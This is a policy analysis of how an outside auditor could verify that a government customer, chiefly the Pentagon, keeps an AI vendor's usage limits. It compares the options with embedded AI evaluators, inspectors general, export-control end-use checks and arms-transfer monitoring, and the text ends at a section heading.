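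A SOC 2 report on a vendor might show that only a few employees could open customers' prompts. It would not show what customers used the model for, because the auditor examines the vendor's controls and does not check whether customers follow an acceptable-use clause. An agency could run a forbidden surveillance program on a service with a flawless SOC 2 report, and the strict access controls would make it harder for the vendor's staff to notice. The report could still help someone auditing how customers used the model if it covered the logging system and showed that the system had worked reliably.

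### What an audit of use would require

To audit a classified system, an auditor needs both a security clearance and a "need to know" the particular information. The agency normally decides who has a need to know, so it could keep out a fully cleared auditor unless the contract commits it in advance to granting access.

The auditor must be able to read the log, the second record used to check its completeness, and the case files that explain why someone made a search, and must also be able to interview users. The Defense Department's inspector general had trouble getting both records and an interview in 2025, when reviewing Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss strikes in Yemen. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. The Department did not give the office a complete set of the messages, so the office relied partly on those that *The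 Atlantic* had published. It still concluded that he had broken Department policy, but it might not have been able to without the published messages.

An auditor who finds a breach must be allowed to tell someone who can act on it. Publishing the findings would serve the public best, but much of the evidence may be classified. In that case, the auditor could give the full report to a congressional committee and send the vendor an unclassified statement of whether the agency complied with each limit. If only the agency receives the report, it can ignore the findings without anyone else knowing.

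### Audit clauses in software licenses

Software vendors have long audited their customers, mainly to find unpaid use. Standard business licenses from Oracle and Microsoft, for example, let the vendor check, with notice, whether a customer is using more copies than it bought. Large customers accept these clauses, so an outside check on how they use a product would not be new to them.

US federal buyers accept them too, with changes. GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2023), known as GSAR 552.212-4, contains a paragraph (w) that rewrites parts of a vendor's license when the user is a federal agency. This paragraph does not give the vendor a right to audit. It applies to any clause in the vendor's own agreement that already permits an audit of "the end user's compliance with this agreement," and makes three changes:

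- If the audit finds discrepancies, the vendor may charge the agency.
- If the agency disputes the charge, it owes nothing until the dispute process ends.
- The vendor pays for any audit it requests.

GSA's *Commercial Supplier Agreements–Unenforceable Clauses* (2018) has nearly identical wording for contracts under other parts of the procurement rules.

An AI vendor could therefore write a right to audit acceptable use into its license, and these terms would not remove it. But they provide for a charge, which suits an agency that has 600 users on a license for 500 better than one that has run a forbidden search, which has no obvious price. The vendor would also have to keep supplying the agency during a dispute. The audit right would need to be in the contract at award, because the vendor cannot later add terms that change the government's obligations unless the government agrees. It would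 also have to comply with the rules on government data in GSA's newer AI clause, which overrides conflicting vendor terms.

These terms may not apply to military AI contracts. An other transaction agreement, a government deal made outside the standard procurement rules, gives the vendor an audit right only if the parties write one in.

A duty to monitor use can bind the military, as a copyright case against the US Navy shows. The German company Bitmanagement let the Navy copy its 3D graphics program widely, on the understanding that license-tracking software would limit how many people used it at once. The Navy put the program on hundreds of thousands of computers without tracking it properly. In 2021, a federal appeals court held that the tracking was a condition of the license and that the Navy had infringed the company's copyright. The trial court later awarded Bitmanagement $154,400 of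 the hundreds of millions of dollars it had sought.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, both companies agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. These evaluators examine the companies' models and safety practices, not their customers. OpenAI's first assessments, for instance, cover models during training and the company's internal use. But the arrangements still show what a powerful organization will let outsiders see and how much of it they may publish.

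Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

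Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and that METR may publicly state whether it considers them justified. One category is customer data, so if METR's staff happened to find evidence that a customer had broken its contractual limits, Anthropic could keep that evidence out of the public report.

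The first results show how much redaction can matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help rival developers. METR could tell readers about the redactions and list what it could not discuss. If it could not, readers might have thought the published evidence was all there was.

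OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their access is narrower than the "employee level" access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasted the pilot with that promise, and Transluce states that its access is not comparable to employee-level access.

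Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the assessment's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

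Apollo Research has a larger project, with six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One of the project's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In an audit of an agency, this rule would protect people from careless accusations based on one conversation, but it would also let the agency keep an analyst's admission out of the report if the log did not support it.

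The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Neither METR at Anthropic nor Transluce at OpenAI receives payment from the company, beyond things like computing and workspace. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies. Gyges (2026) still answered "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants.

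An outside evaluator working in the Pentagon would be at even greater risk of losing access than one at an AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators partly to win public trust. A military unit has less need of public trust and could end the evaluator's access when asked about something embarrassing.

### Comparing the possible auditors

| Who checks | Access | Independence | Powers | Recent capacity |
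|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor staff with clearances | What the customer and contract allow | Work for a company that wants to keep the customer | Can alert cleared colleagues at the vendor | OpenAI's contract provides for engineers inside the military |
| Commercial auditor | Set by contract, plus clearances | Bound by professional rules, but someone pays the fee | Can refuse to give a clean opinion | Accounting firms already audit parts of the Pentagon's finances |
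| Nonprofit evaluator | By invitation | May refuse payment, but may have social ties to the vendor | Can publish, subject to redactions | METR has six people at Anthropic |
| Inspector general | Broad legal right to the agency's records | Inside the agency; the president can dismiss the office's head | Can investigate, recommend and report to Congress | The president dismissed many in 2025 |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Broad legal right, weaker for intelligence | Works for Congress | Can publish and recommend, and sue for some records | Roughly 3,500 staff in 2025, for the whole government |
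| Congressional committee | Can demand classified briefings and records | Outside the agency, but partisan | Can subpoena, hold hearings and cut funding | Few staff; priorities change with elections |

The Pentagon's financial audits show that auditors may be unable to reach a conclusion when records are poor. Commercial firms and government auditors, supervised by the inspector general, have examined the Department's accounts every year since 2018. In each of the first eight years, the inspector general could not give an opinion on the accounts as a whole because the Department could not supply enough reliable evidence. An auditor of AI use could also be unable to give an opinion if the logs were poor. Reporting that would be more informative than giving a clean opinion based on too little evidence, but it would not establish whether anyone had broken a limit.

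An inspector general has the best access of any candidate overseer outside the chain of command, and does not need an invitation from the unit under examination. The office can also subpoena documents from contractors. But the law lets the Secretary of Defense block an audit that requires access to operational plans or intelligence, if the Secretary decides that national security requires it. An auditor would need those records to check limits on weapons and surveillance. The inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days if the Secretary blocks an audit.

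Inspectors general are also less secure in their jobs than they were. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who had sued. The Defense Department's office was still able to criticize the Secretary in its Signal review, which it completed under an acting head, but a successor might reasonably worry about doing so.

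GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is safer from that kind of pressure because its head does not report to the president. It can sue an agency for records, except those on activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Its best-known suit, against Vice President Dick Cheney, failed in 2002. GAO has studied how the Pentagon buys AI, so it has some of the relevant expertise. A congressional committee could ask it to check whether the Pentagon honored a particular limit.

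Committees have the strongest formal powers, but enforcing a subpoena against an unwilling administration can take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 but did not hear his testimony until June 2021. A committee would probably do better to order an audit and question officials about the results than to read the logs itself.

### The argument over a veto

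The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their commanders must decide how to use force, and that no private company should be able to stop a lawful operation. Michael's account of having to call Anthropic in real time is the most concrete example of this worry. A company might answer slowly or refuse for its own reasons.

Anthropic replies that it never wanted a veto. Amodei wrote in February that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and that Anthropic had "never challenged that fundamental prerogative." On this view, a usage limit is an ordinary contract term, which the Department can reject and buy from someone else, as it eventually did.

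Both arguments have some force because they address different things. A ban that the Department has signed takes an option away from a commander, even if nobody at the company approves or rejects individual operations. But the Department agrees to the ban in advance, when it can still refuse. A company that approves operations one by one has much more power, since it can decide during a crisis.

An official overseer could check a limit without having either kind of power. For example, an inspector general could examine the Department's use of a model every six months and report any breach to the Secretary and the armed services committees. The vendor would receive only a short unclassified result. Nobody at the vendor would read a prompt or know about an operation beforehand, and the inspector general could not delay a strike. The Justice Department's reviews of FBI searches work in a similar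 way.

This would address the Pentagon's main concern, but not all of its concerns. The vendor could still threaten to leave over a breach, though the contract could reduce this risk by requiring long notice or letting the vendor leave only at renewal. Officials might also dislike having a public watchdog enforce a company's rules, although the inspector general would be checking a promise the government itself made when the Department signed the limit.

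It would also partly meet Anthropic's concern, since the company could learn whether the Department had kept its promise, which it could not do with Claude Gov. Critics of the Department would still have good reasons to object, because the president could dismiss the inspector general, the Secretary could block the audit, and the Department could classify the details. An audit six months later would also be too late to save anyone killed by a forbidden weapon. For the limit on weapons, a check before deployment would be more useful, even if it gave the overseer some power to delay.

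A contract also cannot require an inspector general to audit compliance, because inspectors general choose most of their own audits. Congress could require such audits by law, as it did for FBI searches.

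## What export-control checks have been able to establish

Auditing how customers use AI would be fairly new, but US officials have long checked whether foreign buyers of American goods keep similar promises. Exporters of lasers, machine tools and computer chips often need a government license, which can limit who may have the goods and what they may do with them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends officers abroad to see whether buyers respect those limits. BIS calls this an end-use check.

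### From the license to the visit

Suppose an American company wants to sell a precision laser to a foreign laboratory. The company applies for a license that names the laboratory and the intended use, and BIS may add conditions, such as keeping the laser at one address. Before deciding, BIS can order a pre-license check of whether the laboratory is a genuine and suitable buyer. After delivery, it can order a post-shipment verification to see whether the laser is there and whether the laboratory is using it as agreed. BIS also checks some exports that do not need a license.

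The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how export-control checks are carried out. The audit concerns goods that might reach Russia or Belarus. An analyst searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes a check. If a supervisor approves, the analyst notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, usually based at a US embassy or consulate, then arranges a date with the host government, visits the site and collects evidence such as photographs.

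The officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying with the license and the regulations. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, such as a laser that has gone to another company. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or had no office at its stated address.

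Even a favorable rating is limited, because the officer sees the laser on only one day, usually after the laboratory has had notice of the visit. If the laboratory used the laser for weapons research in March and stopped before the officer arrived in June, the visit might reveal nothing.

### How much BIS checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks. BIS had only 11 of these officers in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and Congress has since provided money to hire more.

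These checks cover a tiny share of trade. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024. BIS selected 174 of them for a post-shipment check, or about one in 10,000. If 50 of the exports had gone to forbidden users and BIS had chosen its 174 at random, it would have had about a 0.5% chance of picking at least one of the 50. BIS analysts look for suspicious shipments, which improves the odds. If that made each pick 100 times as likely to be one of the 50, the chance would rise to about 39%.

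BIS objects to comparing its checks with all exports because most exports are outside its jurisdiction and many others, such as farm products, pose little risk. This is fair, and it means BIS checks a larger share of risky goods than of all exports. But BIS also rejected the auditors' recommendation to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying that an arbitrary number would encourage officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for its checks.

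The clearest figures cover the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 of them favorable (80%), 38 unfavorable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%). It cited the nearly 20% that were not favorable as proof that its checks work. Those results show that officers found problems, but not how many diverted shipments BIS never checked. The auditors concluded that BIS had "no real ability to measure" how much the checks improved compliance.

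### Lost files and unfinished checks

Some checks produced little because of how staff handled them in the office. For the audit on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined 157 checks in detail and found that 111 lacked supporting records in BIS's case system. Analysts later supplied documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the officer's trip report. Analysts also differed in how they chose shipments, with one searching the previous 12 months of records and another going back as far as five years.

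The audit on China found that 99 of the 642 checks from fiscal years 2020 to 2024 were still open, and that 23 of those had never taken place. BIS's managers learned this only from the auditors. In 13 other cases, analysts had not put companies with unsatisfactory results on the internal watch list, so the companies' future license applications might not have received extra scrutiny.

### Blue Lantern and its unfavorable rate

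The State Department licenses commercial exports of weapons and other defense goods, and monitors them through a similar program called Blue Lantern. The Arms Export Control Act requires this monitoring, as the Department's *Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* explains. Checks can take place before the Department issues a license, before shipment or after delivery. Separate programs monitor arms that the US government itself supplies to other governments.

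In fiscal year 2025, the Department began checks on more than 390 licenses or applications in 82 countries. It closed more than 350 cases and rated 27% of them unfavorable, down from over a third the year before. The Department looks for cases with warning signs, partly by comparing the names on applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entries, so the unfavorable share should be higher than it would be in a random sample of American arms exports.

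The Department also uses "unfavorable" more broadly than BIS does. The most common reason was refusal to cooperate (55 cases), which BIS would normally call "unverified." In 29 cases the Department had damaging information about a foreign party or considered it unreliable, and in 20 it could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods. These are good reasons to withhold a license, but none of them proves that anyone misused a weapon.

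The regional rates are even less reliable as measures of compliance. In South and Central Asia, the unfavorable rate rose from 17% to 50% in one year, while in sub-Saharan Africa it fell from 40% to 10%. South and Central Asia accounted for only about 16 of the new checks, so a few cases could cause a swing of that size.

### When a buyer or its government refuses

BIS can put a company on its Unverified List if it cannot confirm through a check that the company is legitimate and reliable. Exporters can then no longer supply that company under license exceptions, which let them ship certain goods without an individual license. They must also get a signed statement from the company before shipping goods that need no license. The Entity List is stricter, because it requires a license for whatever goods the company's entry specifies. BIS says it granted only 16 new licenses for companies on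 this list in the last three quarters of 2025. It granted more than 2,100 under the Biden administration, so the effect of a listing depends on who is in office.

Sometimes the company is willing but its government will not allow the visit. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security made a government's sustained refusal to cooperate a possible reason for putting a company on the Entity List, even if the company had done nothing wrong. The bureau's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) also added 31 Chinese parties to that milder list, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and several universities.

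A separate policy memorandum set deadlines for these checks, according to an article on JD Supra, a legal news site. If a check has not happened within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the host government's lack of cooperation still prevents the check after another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

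China's cooperation improved quickly. BIS official Kevin Kurland, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024), said that China had not allowed a check for more than two years before the policy. BIS then completed over 130 in a year. The inspector general's figures show a similar jump in fiscal year 2023, which began six days before the policy:

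| Fiscal year | Post-shipment checks selected in China and Hong Kong | Exports there, in millions | Exports for each check, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 | 10,300 |

The checks listed for 2021 and 2022 seem to contradict Kurland, but the table includes Hong Kong, where BIS may have had better access, and some of the checks BIS selected never took place.

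China also began lifting its Covid-19 restrictions in December 2022, which would have made visits easier. But that same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the removal of a net 25 Chinese parties from its restricted lists after successful checks. Those checks must have taken place earlier, so the deadlines probably explain much of the progress.

The same deadlines did not lead Russia to allow inspections. BIS moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because it could not complete its checks on them. Russia already faced strict export controls over its invasion of Ukraine, so its companies had much less American trade to lose than Chinese companies did.

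BIS has not always used the penalty, either. Of the 94 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus, only eight led to an addition to the Unverified List. Analysts told the auditors that they should have nominated parties in 19 cases. In one case, a company had ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody followed up. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

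### Advanced AI chips

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, partly because of their military value. An officer can inspect these chips by counting them and reading their serial numbers. But they are small and valuable, and a buyer can resell them through several companies before anyone inspects them.

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. BIS, which helped lead the investigation, describes it as the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. If the charges are true, the buyers named in the paperwork were never meant to keep the servers.

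NVIDIA and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that smugglers were getting the company's most advanced chips into China. But on December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US officials are investigating for possible smuggling. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang learned of a government investigation in 2024. NVIDIA later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centers. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and its reluctance does not prove smuggling, but NVIDIA could not settle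 the question by itself. Huang said NVIDIA was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates "through media reports, just as you are."

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators in writing that NVIDIA had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. He also wrote that he believed NVIDIA had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That statement could be true even if many chips reached China, because it depends on what NVIDIA believed about its customers.

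### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips as the options.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away, so it cannot be in China. The chip has to sign the reply with a key built into it, or a different machine nearby could answer in its place. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. A chip that stops replying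 might have been smuggled or switched off, and someone would have to go and look to find out which.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. They did not put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm it.

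*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version lists "periodic" inspections as one option but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also considers the deadlines far too long. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the bill's requirement.

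In early December, Congress was still considering the bill for inclusion in the annual defense package. On the day of Huang's testimony, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding a group of measures on chip sales to China to that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Commerce had already issued an interim rule in November to close a loophole in the chip controls. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang.

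The U.S. government can now license exports of some advanced chips to China case by case, after it stopped presuming in January 2026 that it would refuse them. The law firm Miller & Chevalier writes that exporters must meet security, testing and production criteria. Individual licenses may also require audits after delivery, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not normally publish license terms.

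Even perfect tracking would show only where a chip is. As Mollman notes, lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies could use restricted chips remotely. A chip could be at its approved address in Malaysia and respond correctly to every tracking signal while being used to train a model for a customer in China. An inspector would need the data center's records of who rented the chip and for what to detect that.

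### How AI contracts differ

A forbidden search of Americans' travel records has no serial number or fixed location and may take only seconds, so an auditor could not find it by visiting an agency and inspecting the computers. But if a vendor or cloud company hosts the model, each call can leave a record that an auditor can examine months later. Advance notice of an audit also matters less if the agency has been sending out the hourly hashes described earlier, because they would expose last-minute changes to the log.

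Downloaded weights are harder to check than chips or hosted models. The customer need not log how the weights are used, and copying them, unlike stealing a chip, leaves nothing missing.

A foreign company risks losing access to American goods if it turns away an export control officer, but an agency that turns away a vendor's auditor usually faces no penalty unless the contract provides one. The parties could borrow BIS's deadlines and require the agency to admit an agreed auditor within 60 days of a request. If the agency did not, the auditor would report the limit as "unverified," and after another 60 days the vendor could stop supplying new versions of the model. This would give the agency a reason to cooperate and let the vendor respond to a refusal without alleging a breach it could not prove.

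This would probably work less well for a single AI vendor than it did for BIS, because BIS's restrictions apply to every American exporter. A Chinese company on the Entity List cannot get around them by ordering the same goods from a different American supplier. The Pentagon, by contrast, replaced Claude with models from OpenAI and xAI, so it might prefer a vendor that did not ask for audits.

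## What arms-transfer monitoring has been able to establish

The United States can less easily threaten to cut off American goods to an army it wants as an ally. The Defense Department faces this constraint in Golden Sentry, its standing program for monitoring the arms it supplies to other governments. Recipients promise to keep the weapons safe and to use them only for agreed purposes. The second promise closely resembles an acceptable-use clause.

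### What recipients promise and what officials check

In 1996, Congress required a monitoring program that would give "reasonable assurance," as far as practicable, that recipients honor US restrictions. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), a part of the Pentagon, runs Golden Sentry, and DSCA's *Chapter 8, End Use Monitoring (EUM)* sets out its rules. Recipients make four main promises when they accept the weapons:

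| Promise | Main check | What the check can show |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the items about as well as the US would | Inspection of the storage site | Whether locks, guards and records are adequate that day |
| Give them to nobody else without written US consent | Count by serial number | Whether each item is still there |
| Use them only for the intended purpose | No regular check; officials rely mostly on outside reports | Whatever the report and any inquiry establish |
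| Let US officials observe, and give them information | Visits and requests | Whether the recipient cooperates |

Agreements for sales of major arms since late 1999 must also state that the United States may verify credible reports of unauthorized use, which gives it a formal right to investigate how the arms are used.

Routine monitoring applies to nearly everything in the program. US military staff at the embassy must observe at least one item each quarter, and they usually do so during other work. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), a study of El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, describes one check in which staff looked at a social media post showing a US-supplied plane carrying Covid-19 vaccines, and another in which they watched five helicopters fly at an Independence Day celebration.

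Enhanced monitoring is much stricter and applies to sensitive items such as Stinger missiles and some night vision devices. US inspectors normally certify the storage site before delivery. Embassy staff then inspect the site again each year and count every item by serial number. DSCA also sends its own teams to review the work of the embassy staff and the recipient. The recipient is told of these visits well in advance, and the two sides confirm about two weeks beforehand which items the team will see at each site. Advance notice barely weakens a count, because an army that has sold a missile cannot easily get the same serial number back, but it would ruin an inspection meant to catch someone misusing a weapon.

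In May 2026, DSCA tightened its criteria for which items need enhanced monitoring. *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) lists critical technology, built-in cryptography and the danger that a portable weapon will reach someone planning an attack. All three concern weapons or secrets reaching people who should not have them, and the list does not include the risk that the buyer itself will misuse the weapon.

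### What the Pentagon says the program is for

Pentagon officials told GAO that they had designed Golden Sentry to verify that recipients still have the equipment and protect it, not to verify how they use it. In a letter responding to the study, the Pentagon said its staff are "unlikely to observe any misuse" because their visits do not include watching the recipient's operations. It expected to hear about misuse from third parties.

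The Pentagon has described the program in broader terms elsewhere. DSCA's *Golden Sentry End Use Monitoring* says the program holds recipients accountable for "proper use" as well as storage and security. When a member of Congress asked how the government would detect misuse of less conspicuous equipment, the Pentagon and the State Department cited Golden Sentry.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether the program gives reasonable assurance about use. The Pentagon agreed, but in December 2025 it was still working with the State Department to set up the study, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

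### Ukraine

Even counting transferred weapons and equipment was difficult in Ukraine. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) covered items worth $1.699 billion that the United States and its partners had sent by June 2, 2023. Inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion (59%) of these items. There were too few American staff to do the counting, they could not travel freely inside Ukraine, and the Defense Security Cooperation Agency had no procedures for monitoring in a war zone until December 2022.

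An overdue inventory does not mean a weapon is missing. The inspectors did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons, and the Pentagon said it had no evidence of diversion, according to AFP's *Pentagon inspector points to shortfall in Ukraine weapons tracking* (2024).

The backlog then shrank quickly. A December follow-up by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the share of items with overdue inventories had fallen from 60% to 12% by May 2024, although the total value had risen to $2.61 billion. Better American procedures helped, as did letting Ukraine do some of the counting. Where US staff cannot safely go, DSCA may accept the recipient's own records, such as barcode scans. Its database labels those items "Observed by Partner Nation," which usefully shows who did the counting. Ukraine's inventories also exposed discrepancies in the American database. But some of the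 improvement came from replacing independent checks with the recipient's own reports.

Missiles are also used up when fired, so if a Ukrainian unit reports that it fired a Javelin, an inspector at the storage site cannot tell whether it did or whether someone sold the missile. The January 2024 evaluation found that the US office in Ukraine had not enforced the rules for reporting losses and firings.

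### Guatemala and its neighbors

Between 2013 and 2018, the United States delivered 220 Jeeps to Guatemala for task forces that fight drug trafficking near the borders. On August 31, 2018, President Jimmy Morales announced that he would not renew the mandate of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission, which was reportedly investigating his campaign's finances. That day, seven of the Jeeps, with mounted weapons, circled the US embassy, and witnesses later saw them parked outside the commission's headquarters. A Guatemalan official said the Jeeps were there to protect "justice and security entities." The Pentagon concluded that Guatemala had repeatedly misused the Jeeps, and in February 2019 it stopped giving the task forces equipment and training.

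GAO identified four other allegations that the Pentagon and the State Department had reviewed. Three involved patrols in Guatemala City, one of them on a university campus whose students had protested against Morales. The fourth involved a 2021 protest against a mining company, and officials could not determine when or where the photographs were taken. The agencies had initially recorded only one of the five allegations, so they could not easily have noticed that the same task force kept appearing in them.

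They also opened no official investigation. The Jeeps had come through a counternarcotics law that Golden Sentry does not cover, so the State Department decided that investigating was not its job. The Pentagon said its role was only to report allegations to the State Department. Officials added that they would have responded the same way if the program had covered the Jeeps. In June 2026, the Pentagon adopted a policy under which the two departments will identify who should investigate such cases.

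The August incident came to light without an inspection, since it took place outside the embassy. The Intercept also obtained Guatemalan police documents that showed a pattern of transfers and uses outside the donation terms in the preceding months. The terms made the misuse easier to recognize because they reserved the Jeeps for drug operations near the border, so there was no obvious reason for one to be patrolling a university in the capital.

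Monitoring of custody was also poor. In El Salvador, a Pentagon list showed 303 items that needed enhanced monitoring, but US staff had monitored only 35 because they wrongly thought the other 268 did not need it. In Honduras, one spreadsheet had no record of checks on 70 night vision devices, while another showed every check as complete. Officials said the second was probably wrong. The staff who did the checks had also drawn up the lists of what to check, and nobody was assigned to verify those lists.

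### Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in Yemen

The war in Yemen offers the clearest comparison between custody and conduct, because the same agencies faced allegations about both involving the same two customers, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). GAO's *Yemen* covers fiscal years 2015 to 2021, when the Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion in military support to the two countries.

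Officials from both departments investigated allegations that the UAE had passed American armored vehicles to its partners in Yemen without permission, and that Saudi Arabia had dropped two anti-tank missiles from the air in 2015 and lost control of them. The State Department said it had investigated every allegation of an unauthorized transfer.

Allegations about airstrikes had a different outcome. The UN estimated that the Saudi-led coalition carried out about 23,000 strikes from March 2015 to August 2021, killing or injuring more than 18,000 civilians. A UN team published detailed accounts of dozens of them, including strikes on weddings, funerals and hospitals. Yet the Pentagon had not reported any possible unauthorized use of the equipment it had sold to the two countries, and the State Department could not show that it had investigated any such use. Aruba Today's *GAO* reports that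 the State Department disputed the overall conclusion and said it had supplied evidence of its oversight. GAO replied that the documents did not change its finding.

Part of the difficulty was that neither department's policies defined "misuse" or "unauthorized use." Officials said that a strike that harmed civilians would not necessarily qualify. That is reasonable, since a lawful strike can kill civilians, but without a definition, staff had no clear test for deciding which strikes to report. DSCA expected staff to report a strike only if they had credible information that it violated the law of war, and US Central Command officials did not know how staff would obtain that information.

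The Pentagon also cited sovereignty, saying that foreign governments do not always share information about their operations. The US military office in Saudi Arabia had more than 140 American advisers, so it had plenty of contact with the Saudis. The office also manages most US arms sales there, and its officials said that when preparing new sales, they generally did not consider how Saudi Arabia had used earlier equipment.

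A State Department adviser had helped the coalition set up its own team of investigators. They described 48 investigations at press briefings and found the coalition responsible for civilian casualties in eight. Those findings show that a customer will sometimes admit fault. But the UN team was concerned that the investigators often blamed "technical error" and that the coalition did not appear to change its procedures in response.

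The State Department issued guidance in August 2023 for responding to reports that American weapons had harmed civilians. The Pentagon's guidance on reporting misuse was still unfinished in early 2026, according to GAO.

### Israel and the written assurances

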